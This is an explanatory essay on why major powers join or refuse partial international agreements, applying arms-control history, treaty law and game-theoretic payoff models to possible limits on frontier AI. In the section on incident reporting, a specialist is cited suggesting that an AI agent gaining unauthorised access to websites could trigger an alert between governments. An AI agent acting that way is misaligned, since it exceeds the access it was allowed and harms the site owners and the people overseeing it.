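# Why major powers join or decline partial international agreements on AI capabilities

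## What a partial agreement is and how a state joins or refuses one

In a partial agreement, states restrict one class of technology or conduct and leave related ones unrestricted. Rivals have long made such agreements, mostly about weapons. For example, two countries may give up one type of missile and keep building the rest. Since 2023 governments have also negotiated over texts on artificial intelligence (AI), but it is an open question whether they could agree to restrict frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Past weapons treaties offer no simple answer, because the same major power will join one narrow treaty and walk out of another.

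The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a clear example of a partial agreement. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional (Egel and Vaynman 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*). Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft stayed legal, as did most of the weapons the two countries had aimed at each other.

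### What it is not

A general treaty aims to settle a whole field at once, but where the field ends is partly a matter of opinion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear test explosion, whereas the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had not banned underground tests. The 1996 treaty is general if the field is testing but partial if it is nuclear weapons, because states that join may keep their arsenals. India objected to it on that ground. According to a United Nations (1996) press release, India's envoy complained that the nuclear powers had refused even to discuss eliminating their weapons within a fixed time, and called the text "a flawed document".

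A non-binding declaration sets out what governments intend but creates no legal duty. Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create rights and duties, not on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists the 1992 Rio Declaration as only a statement of aspirations, but the 1984 British-Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as a treaty. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign Office, 1980), the 1969 agreement that codifies how states make treaties, also requires a treaty to be in writing. A spoken promise between ministers can still bind their states if they intend it to, though such promises are rare.

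A confidence-building measure helps each side understand what the other is doing, so that neither mistakes an accident or an exercise for an attack, but it doesn't restrict any technology. A hotline is the simplest example, and the AI incident channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* is another. Egel and Vaynman adopt Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's definition of arms control, which covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or cheaper to prepare for. That definition includes both hotlines and missile bans. The term "partial agreement" is narrower and covers only agreements that require someone to stop doing something or not to start.

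A partial agreement also requires at least two states to agree. American export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad, sharply restrict one class of technology, but they are not an agreement with China because China never agreed to them.

### Building, deploying and using

An AI agreement can restrict which systems people build, which they release, or how they use them. American politicians discussed all three kinds of restriction within about two weeks in November 2026.

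VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in practically every field. An agreement to ban it would limit building, so nobody could train such a system, even to keep it in a locked laboratory.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Washington expected to exchange best practices with Beijing for testing advanced models before their release. Exchanging practices would not restrict anyone. A rule that no company may release a model until it passes an agreed test would be a deployment limit, though the company could still build the model and use it internally.

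Bessent also gave an example of a limit on use. He said, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Either country could still build AI as capable as it liked and install it in every headquarters, so long as a person took part in the decisions. It is unclear how firm the understanding is. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains it, and in the Chinese account that Rediff relays, Xi speaks only of keeping AI under human control in general.

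A "capability limit" restricts what AI systems people may build, or what those systems may be able to do. The term includes bans on building a system but not rules on how it is used. A release rule is a capability limit only in a weak sense, because it caps what the public can get while the developer, or the government behind the developer, may keep a stronger system. Any such system is what matters to a rival worried about a secret military programme.

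### The steps of joining

A state can join a non-binding text just by endorsing it, but joining a treaty usually takes two separate acts, often years apart. Even after a state has completed both, the treaty may still not bind anyone.

| Step | What the state does | What it then owes |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Puts its name to a non-binding text | Nothing in law; its reputation is at stake |
| Signature | Signs a treaty that still needs ratification | A duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join |
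| Ratification | Gives its final consent, usually after approval at home | Full compliance once the treaty is in force |
| Entry into force | Nothing more: the treaty's own conditions come true | Performance in good faith; domestic law is no excuse |
| Reservation | Excludes or changes a clause for itself when signing or ratifying | Everything except that clause |
| Withdrawal | Gives notice under the treaty's terms | Compliance until the notice runs out |

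These rules come from the Vienna Convention, which the United States has never ratified, according to *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* on Kris Yotam's wiki. But states treat the basic rules as customary law, which applies without a signature. A state that stays outside a treaty is not bound by its rules (Article 34), except those that have also become customary law.

The table omits some details of how these steps work. Routine treaties between two states often become binding on signature, without ratification. A state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force has the same interim duty as a signatory, but only as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed". A lawyer could argue that the test ban treaty's entry into force, still pending after thirty years, has been unduly delayed.

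If a state uses a reservation to exempt itself from a clause, the other parties owe it nothing under that clause either. Where only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the understanding that all would apply it in full, every party has to accept the reservation. A reservation to a two-country deal on AI would therefore amount to a counter-offer.

Most arms treaties contain a withdrawal clause. Where a treaty has none, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. In a bilateral treaty, a material breach by one side also entitles the other to suspend or end the treaty.

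Many agreements stall before they enter into force. By default, a treaty takes effect when every negotiating state has consented to it. Most treaties with many parties instead require a fixed number of ratifications, and a few require ratification by particular states. The nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries and is not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that the treaty had 179 parties in September 2026 but still lacked nine of the 44. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia ratified but later withdrew its ratification.

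### Consensus and majority

Negotiators have to adopt a treaty's text before any state can sign it, and the voting rule for adoption determines who can block it. By default, Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the states that drew up the treaty. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

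The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body in which states negotiate arms treaties, works under the strictest version. Rule 18 of its rules of procedure requires decisions to be made by consensus, which its members interpret as giving each of them a veto. The Acronym Institute points out that an objector need not give a reason. The veto applies to procedural as well as substantive decisions, and the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* blames it for the members' failure to agree even on a programme of work.

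India vetoed the test ban in August 1996. Australia then announced that it would take the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it, according to IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996). On 10 September, the Assembly voted 158 to 3 in favour, with 5 abstentions. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) lists the United States, China and Russia in favour, and India, Bhutan and Libya against.

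The UN General Assembly can get round a veto by adopting a treaty itself, but it cannot make states join. The *CTBT Resolution* (1996) adopted the nuclear test ban treaty and called upon all states to sign it. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries ratify it, and India is one of them, so India could still stop it from taking effect after losing the power to block the text. With a shorter list, the treaty might have taken effect without some of the countries it was meant to bind. I would expect the same trade-off in any treaty on frontier models, where a majority of the Assembly could adopt a text without the states that build them.

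### Four ways to refuse

A state can stay out of an agreement at any of four points, and the point it chooses may suggest what could lead it to join.

A state can decline to negotiate at all, and if it objects to the subject itself, better drafting will not change its mind. Egel and Vaynman write that the United States has worked hard to keep limits on missile defence out of its arms talks since it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, it conceded only a broad mention of missile defence in the preamble. On AI, Trump has declared, according to VOA, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while his officials were still talking to Beijing about AI risks.

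Blocking the text is a stronger act, because the blocking state tries to deny the agreement to everyone else too. India did this in Geneva. It had taken part in the talks and demanded a timetable for nuclear disarmament, so in principle the other states knew what would win its support, but they were not willing to agree to it.

A government that signs a treaty without ratifying it may want the treaty but be unable to win the domestic approval it needs. The United States signed the nuclear test ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. China also signed on the first day and has not ratified the treaty.

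Finally, a state can join and then leave, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. Russia took a more unusual step with the test ban, which it ratified in 2000. In 2023 it withdrew its ratification to "mirror" the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia remains a signatory and must still not act against the treaty's purpose.

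Refusal to join the test ban has not led to much testing so far. According to the head of the test ban's organisation, cited in The Korea Times, there have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The unfinished treaty may not be the reason for the decline, since the United States had given up full-scale tests in 1992, four years before it signed. In late 2025, both Washington and Moscow threatened to resume testing.

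### The major powers

"Major power" here chiefly means the United States, China and Russia, whose absence can make an agreement much less valuable to everyone else. All three are indispensable to agreements on nuclear weapons, but the United States and China matter most for frontier models because they are competing for the lead. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said in remarks reported by VOA that the United States has the advantage and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Russia has no comparable position in frontier AI, but it can still block a text wherever the consensus rule applies.

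### A hard case: reporting accidents

An agreement does not limit AI capability if a state could keep it perfectly and still build any system it liked. For example, two governments might promise to tell each other whenever one of their AI systems causes a serious accident. That promise would not restrict what either could build. An informal promise of this sort is a confidence-building measure.

A binding promise by two governments to alert each other to grave AI incidents is harder to classify. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI developers to report such incidents to it. Only then could the two sides agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. A promise backed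 by these rules compels people to act and forbids them from keeping such incidents secret, so it technically meets the definition of a partial agreement, though a very limited one.

A rule that only requires accidents to be reported to other governments does not limit capabilities. Companies might run fewer reckless experiments if they knew a foreign government would hear about the failures, but that is a guess, and they would still be free to run them. The reporting rule would become part of a capability limit if the governments added a consequence, such as requiring a developer to stop training after a reportable accident until it has found the cause, because a state could then no longer build whatever it liked and still keep its promise.

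## When restraint pays, for the leader and for the follower

Two rivals can both be better off if neither builds a weapon, and still both build it, because each does best by building while the other holds back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and political scientists have long used it to model arms control. The model shows when a partial agreement can hold without a world government to enforce it. It also shows, if one number is changed, why a state might refuse an agreement that nobody could cheat on.

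### The basic calculation

Suppose two states, A and B, choose every year between holding back and racing. The payoffs below, which use conventional textbook numbers, measure how well each state does in that year.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In a single year, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The usual labels are T (temptation) for 5, R (reward) for 3, P (punishment) for 1 and S (sucker's payoff) for 0.

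If the two states face each other year after year, each can threaten to race forever after the first violation, while holding back as long as the other does. Whether the threat works depends on how much they care about later years. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff due next year, as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is low when leaders are impatient or doubt that the arrangement will last, since a payoff that may never arrive is worth less.

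Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1−δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.5, restraint and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating only 14. Slow detection raises the discount factor above which restraint is better, because the cheat collects 5 for longer.

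### A state that prefers the race

Now suppose that A is better at racing because it has more money or better engineers. It expects 3.5 a year from a race in which B still gets 1, but only 3 from mutual restraint. Under the formula, A would need a discount factor of at least (5−3)/(5−3.5), or 1.33, to keep to restraint, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot exceed 1.

Cheating has nothing to do with A's refusal. Even if perfect inspections left mutual restraint and mutual racing as the only possible outcomes, A would lose half a point every year by joining. Game theorists call this deadlock. An agreement gets harder to sustain well before A reaches that point:

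| A's yearly payoff from mutual racing | Lowest discount factor at which A keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3.5 | none |

B gains 2 points a year from mutual restraint, while A loses only half a point. If B could give A something worth between 0.5 and 2 points a year, both would come out ahead. So a state in A's position may be rejecting the terms on offer rather than restraint itself, and it has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do in a race.

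### When one violation settles the contest

The threat to race forever deters cheating only if the victim can still race on roughly even terms. Suppose a successful breakout gives the cheater a permanent lead, so that cheating yields 5 points in the first year and 4 in every later year, while restraint yields 3 every year. Cheating is then the better choice at any discount factor. Greater patience increases its advantage over restraint, from a total of 3 points over the whole future at a discount factor of 0.5 to 11 points at 0.9.

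Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a faction in a civil war that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state may weaken its opponents so badly that they can never retaliate. He extends this argument to any dealings between states in which today's outcome affects their relative power later. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests did not have this problem because, as Fearon notes, each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing and could then resume its own.

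A breakout can also fail. If an attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to ordinary racing, the state that cheats can expect an average payoff of 2.5 a year afterwards, and restraint holds at a discount factor of 0.8 or more. Once the chance of success reaches two in three, no discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint. For technology of this kind, measures that lower the chance of success do more to sustain restraint than patient leaders do.

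### Why patient states bargain harder

States must agree on terms before they can keep them, and there are usually many possible terms. Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states face two deals. Each state prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. Each waits for the other to give in, and the delay leaves both worse off. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose.

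A long future makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. If states expect a deal to last for decades, the one that holds out longer enjoys better terms for decades, so holding out is worth more. Patient states also lose less by waiting, because a deal next year is worth nearly as much to them as a deal now. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, and in the equilibrium with the most delay, the states reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. Halving the discount rate in his formula lowers that figure to about 39 percent and doubles the average wait from one year to two.

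A state that loses less without a deal can hold out longer and usually gets its way. But neither side knows exactly how much the other is losing, and a state can only show that it is able to hold out by delaying a deal.

The result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon concedes that if states can offer to split the difference, bargaining theory gives no clear answer, because states settle at once in some versions but still delay for a long time in others. He did not test the model systematically, since there is no good way to measure how heavily a government discounts the future.

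Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output" and that America should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista saw deadlock in such views, meaning that American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon argues instead that Dulles knew the race was expensive but expected the Soviets to tire first and thought the eventual terms would be worth the wait.

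A state in deadlock will not join until its prospects in the race get worse, whereas a state that is holding out will join once it gets its terms or waiting becomes too damaging. The two cases call for different advice, but they can look identical for years.

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) applies the same trade-off to Washington, Moscow and Beijing. A government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand political concessions, so officials who want a deal have reason to hide their interest. American officials would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a deal, and some Russian officials would rather hold back arms control for use in talks on the war. Weisiger also thinks the leaders see little danger in failing to agree. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened their predecessors, and he sees nothing comparable in recent years.

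### What good compliance proves

States keep most of the treaties they join, usually without the threat of punishment. Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and other scholars in what critics call the "managerial school" concluded that punishment matters little. In their view, states usually fall short because the treaty is ambiguous, they lack money or staff, or they suffer an economic shock. If that is right, the payoff model overstates the problem of cheating.

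Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept the finding and reject the conclusion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely bother to write ones they expect to be broken.
2. As a treaty demands more, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping it.
3. A more demanding treaty therefore needs a heavier punishment to hold it together.
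4. States are often unwilling or unable to punish heavily.
5. Most treaties therefore ask for little, and a good record of keeping them is no evidence that states would keep demanding ones without punishment.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a school orchestra. A school board member sees that orchestras make no more mistakes than before when rehearsals are cut, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that the orchestras switched to easier music. A treaty's depth corresponds to the difficulty of the music, and they define it as how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

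The second and third premises draw on a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. At a discount factor of 0.95, even the threat of endless retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The evidence for this conclusion is mixed, though the US-Soviet strategic arms deals of the 1970s fit it well. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, counting those the Soviets were still building, and let both sides add submarine missiles. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty, which Downs and colleagues describe as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, also had the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers displaced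 about 36,000 tons, exceeding the limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced.

The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty are harder to explain. INF abolished a whole class of missile, START cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent, and neither provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues argue that the treaties required less restraint than they seem to have, because the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons was disappearing anyway. That is plausible for START, signed months before the Soviet Union broke up, but less convincing for INF, signed four years earlier.

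Fearon objects that if fear of cheating had kept governments out of valuable agreements, they would have been frustrated and looking hard for better enforcement. He finds little sign of this in the 1950s. Dulles backed a plan for mutual aerial inspection mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control while the United States continued an arms race it was winning.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines whether states comply with treaties because they have made a legal commitment or because of the conditions that led them to make it. It studies Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which bars members who accept it from restricting payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had earlier estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. After accounting for which countries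 choose to accept it, von Stein estimated the effect at 13 points.

Simmons and Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both select governments that mean to comply and change how they behave after joining. Ratification is burdensome, so it tends to attract governments that mean to comply. Joining also puts a government's reputation at stake, so it will try harder than an outsider to comply when conditions turn bad. They calculated that the correction for selection explained only a small part of the gap between the two estimates, and that von Stein's other modelling choices explained most of it. When they compared members with similar non-members, the effect was close to the original figure.

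Even by von Stein's lower estimate, joining has some effect, so Downs and colleagues' argument is incomplete. But currency rules are an easy case, because a government can hardly hide payment restrictions from the banks and importers who have to obey them, and nobody gains a permanent lead by imposing them. The IMF evidence is therefore a weak guide to secret weapons work, where a government may be able to hide a violation and gain a permanent lead from it.

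### Where each side thinks the gap is heading

How much a state gains or loses from a race depends largely on where it stands and where it expects to end up. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in *Texas National Security Review*, lists advantage as one of three aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability. A state seeking advantage can demand tighter limits on its rival than on itself, or propose equal limits on a technology that matters more to the rival. The United States and Britain took the first approach with Japan between the world wars by imposing a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength.

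Freezing both sides at current levels has a similar effect. The leader stays ahead and no longer pays for the race. The follower also saves money but gives up its chance of catching up. On this reasoning, leaders should propose freezes and followers should refuse them, but Dulles, whose side was ahead in 1955, preferred to keep racing.

The difference is in what each side expects to happen to the gap:

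| | Follower expects to catch up | Follower expects to fall further behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expects the follower to catch up** | Leader wants a freeze, follower refuses | Both want a freeze |
| **Leader expects to pull away** | Neither wants a freeze | Follower wants a freeze, leader refuses |

Two governments that agree about who is winning the race can still agree to a freeze, because racing is expensive and dangerous. If they cared only about their position relative to each other, they would agree to one only if each was pessimistic about its own chances. That could not happen if they shared the same forecast, because any trend that worried one government would please the other.

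A follower that fears falling further behind can be eager for limits. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to hold back American technology in areas where the Soviets lagged. He is criticizing the treaty, but his account is also an example of a weaker state finding restraint worthwhile.

A common ceiling set above both sides' current levels has nearly the opposite effect of a freeze. It gives the follower more to gain and the leader more to lose, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the follower catches up. The 1972 interim agreement on missiles fell somewhere between a freeze and a ceiling, since only the Soviet Union still had land-based launchers to finish.

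### Three nuclear powers and no talks

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Since his first term, President Trump has wanted a three-way treaty with Russia and China. China has consistently refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

The size of a state's arsenal affects which limits it has reason to accept. Suppose that two states have 4,000 warheads each and a third has 600. If all three cut their arsenals by half, the ratio between them stays the same, but the smallest is left with 300 and has more reason to fear that an enemy could destroy most of its force in a surprise attack. A common ceiling of 1,500 would let the smallest state add 900 warheads while the others scrapped 2,500 each. The smallest state therefore has good reason to refuse equal percentage cuts, and the other two have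 good reason to refuse a common ceiling.

China's position also affects any treaty between the United States and Russia. Trachtenberg points out that the United States now has to deter two major nuclear powers at once for the first time. A limit shared only with Russia would bind American forces while China's grew, so the American payoff from mutual restraint, R in the payoff model, is lower than it was when Russia was the only serious nuclear rival.

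On 19 November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no talks on reducing weapons. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The declaration has almost no depth by Downs and colleagues' measure, and perfect compliance would prove very little.

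China's stated reason for refusing suggests that it objects to the terms, and that it might negotiate if the other two came down towards its level or once it had built up towards theirs. If China is holding out for better terms, its position should soften as the gap closes. But a government that never intended to accept limits could give the same reason, since it is easy to defend in public and will remain true for years.

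Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, thinks conflicting national aims are a much deeper problem than numbers. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while China and Russia want to replace it with one that suits them better and are building up their forces to do so. He concludes that they will not accept any limit that really constrains them, and that if they do sign one they will look for ways round it. He cites a long record of Soviet and Russian violations, including the breach of the INF Treaty that led Trump to withdraw from it. He also quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who used to say that arms control works best when needed least. The United States could easily agree an arms treaty with Britain and France, for example, but the three countries do not need one.

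Events since he wrote have turned out as he wanted. New START has ended, and no negotiated agreement has replaced it. Even the promise made in Shenzhen fits his advice to keep talking to Moscow and Beijing without letting the talks become negotiations.

Still, Trachtenberg's premises don't support so strong a conclusion. The two states in the payoff table are pure rivals in that each would most like to race while the other holds back, yet both prefer mutual restraint (3) to mutual racing (1). Opposed aims would rule out every partial agreement only if at least one side preferred racing in every class of weapon and on any terms. The Soviet Union also wanted to change the world order, and it still gave up its land-based intermediate-range missiles. Russia later broke the INF Treaty, as Trachtenberg would point out, but this was long after the Soviet Union had destroyed the missiles the treaty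 covered, and decades of partial compliance may be worth having.

### Frontier models

Washington and Beijing could both refuse to freeze frontier AI solely because each expects its position relative to the other to improve. Chinese officials may expect to catch up, as McGuire suggested, while American officials may expect to widen their lead, because export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips and because developers can use their best models to help build the next ones.

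The length of the lead affects how well a freeze would hold. If the United States had a hypothetical six-month lead and China secretly continued at the old pace for six months, China would catch up. If the United States cheated in the same way, it would double its lead. With a two-year lead, the same cheating by China would still leave it 18 months behind. A short lead therefore makes cheating more dangerous to the leader, but it also gives the leader less to protect, which could make an agreement that ends the race more attractive to it.

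Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last. If advanced models speed up AI research enough, a developer with a small lead might keep extending it, and a single successful breakout could decide the contest. Threats of retaliation would then be nearly useless. But rivals may catch up quickly by copying published methods or stealing models. A breakout would then give only a temporary advantage, and the threat to resume racing might be enough to deter it.

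Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, at a level above what either country uses today. American developers would reach the cap first and have to stop there, while Chinese developers closed the gap. China should therefore like the cap better than a freeze, which the United States should prefer. If Fearon is right, the two governments could argue for a long time over where to set the cap, because both would expect to live with the result for many years. Neither could threaten to make a deal without the other, a threat that helps speed up negotiations among many states.

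A shared danger could change the calculation for both the leader and the follower. State A expects 3.5 a year from racing and refuses to join. If A came to believe that it would also lose a point a year to accidents in a two-sided race, its payoff from racing would fall to 2.5. The agreement would then hold at a discount factor of 0.8, whereas before no discount factor was high enough.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good. This suggests that both see some danger, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to avoid it. A serious accident might make them willing to give up more, though Weisiger doubts that scares reliably have this effect. He warns that a nuclear crisis over Ukraine could teach Russian officials that brinkmanship works. An AI disaster could likewise convince one government that it had to get further ahead before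 the next disaster.

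## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the other side would find out about it. In the payoff model, a violator has an advantage for one year before the other side responds. But secret programmes can stay hidden for much longer, and an agreement cannot survive if detection takes too long.

### How late detection can come

Suppose a violation goes unnoticed for L periods. The cheat collects T in each of them and P in every period afterwards, which is worth [T(1−δ^L) + δ^L·P]/(1−δ) in total. Restraint is worth R/(1−δ), so it is at least as good when

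δ^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, six periods pass the test, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53. Seven fail, because 0.9⁷ is 0.48.

| Discount factor | Longest detection delay the agreement survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |

A state that expects to do well in a race needs closer watching. If mutual racing gives it 2 points a year instead of 1, the longest tolerable delay in detecting cheating falls from six periods to three, at a discount factor of 0.9. If cheating can produce a permanent lead within a year, the other side has to detect it within that year, however patient both governments are.

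### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Inspections shorten the delay and cost very little compared with an arms race, yet rivals seldom admit each other's inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to show compliance without endangering the state being inspected. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

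In their model, state A watches and state B might arm. Each round runs as follows:

1. A either starts a costly conflict, which can mean war, sanctions or an arms race, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts the offer or rejects it. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it may invest in arms at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and B can then demand a larger share in every later round.
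4. If the investment fails, A still learns of the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. A already knows that B will arm, so B stays closed only to keep A from learning anything it could use in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix.

In a "closed" deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites. B keeps such a deal if

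δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding the arms race or war, so it is the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. The bracketed term is the chance that B loses this reward after cheating, either because A catches it or because B's new weapons appear. G is how much better off B would be with the weapons than under punishment.

As an illustration, if δ is 0.9, k and λ are both 0.1, S is 0.53 and G is 4, A needs about a 50 percent chance per round of noticing a failed attempt. If G is 5, the required chance rises to about 70 percent. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a total ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since cheating on the ban would change the balance of power more.

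If A's spies are not good enough, only an "open" deal with inspections can work, and only if what the inspectors learn does not make conflict so attractive to A that the deal can no longer satisfy both sides. Suppose conflict is worth 5 to A and 4 to B while B is closed and unarmed, and 8 to B once it is armed. With the other numbers unchanged, a deal is still possible if inspections raise A's value from conflict to 5.4 and its chance of detection to 60 percent. If they raise A's value from conflict to 6, no deal is possible, even with perfect detection.

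In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, however much B stood to gain by arming. This is because they can adjust how they divide what they are disputing, so whichever state gains from restraint can compensate the other. Where governments cannot or will not compensate each other this way, solving the inspection problem may not be enough to secure a deal.

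### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. In the first, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. US intelligence could not provide it, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors.

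Almost all the obstructed visits were to Saddam's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

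Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. The trade-off explains Iraq's obstruction well, but the evidence doesn't show that the war depended on it. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the US government was already trying to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships, and the naval treaties provided for none. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but governments thought these hardly mattered.

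Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that intrusive inspections could work, but Britain would not accept them at home. Its stocks of war material were so low that inspectors would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

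During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count from outside. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the two sides disagreed over inspections. The INF Treaty was an exception because it covered intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. In the early 1980s the United States therefore proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants working on radar and stealth technology.

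The final treaty solved this with a narrower arrangement. American negotiators asked for access to one Soviet missile factory and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The Soviet change of mind also shows why the theory is difficult to test. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, it is hard to measure before seeing whether they sign.

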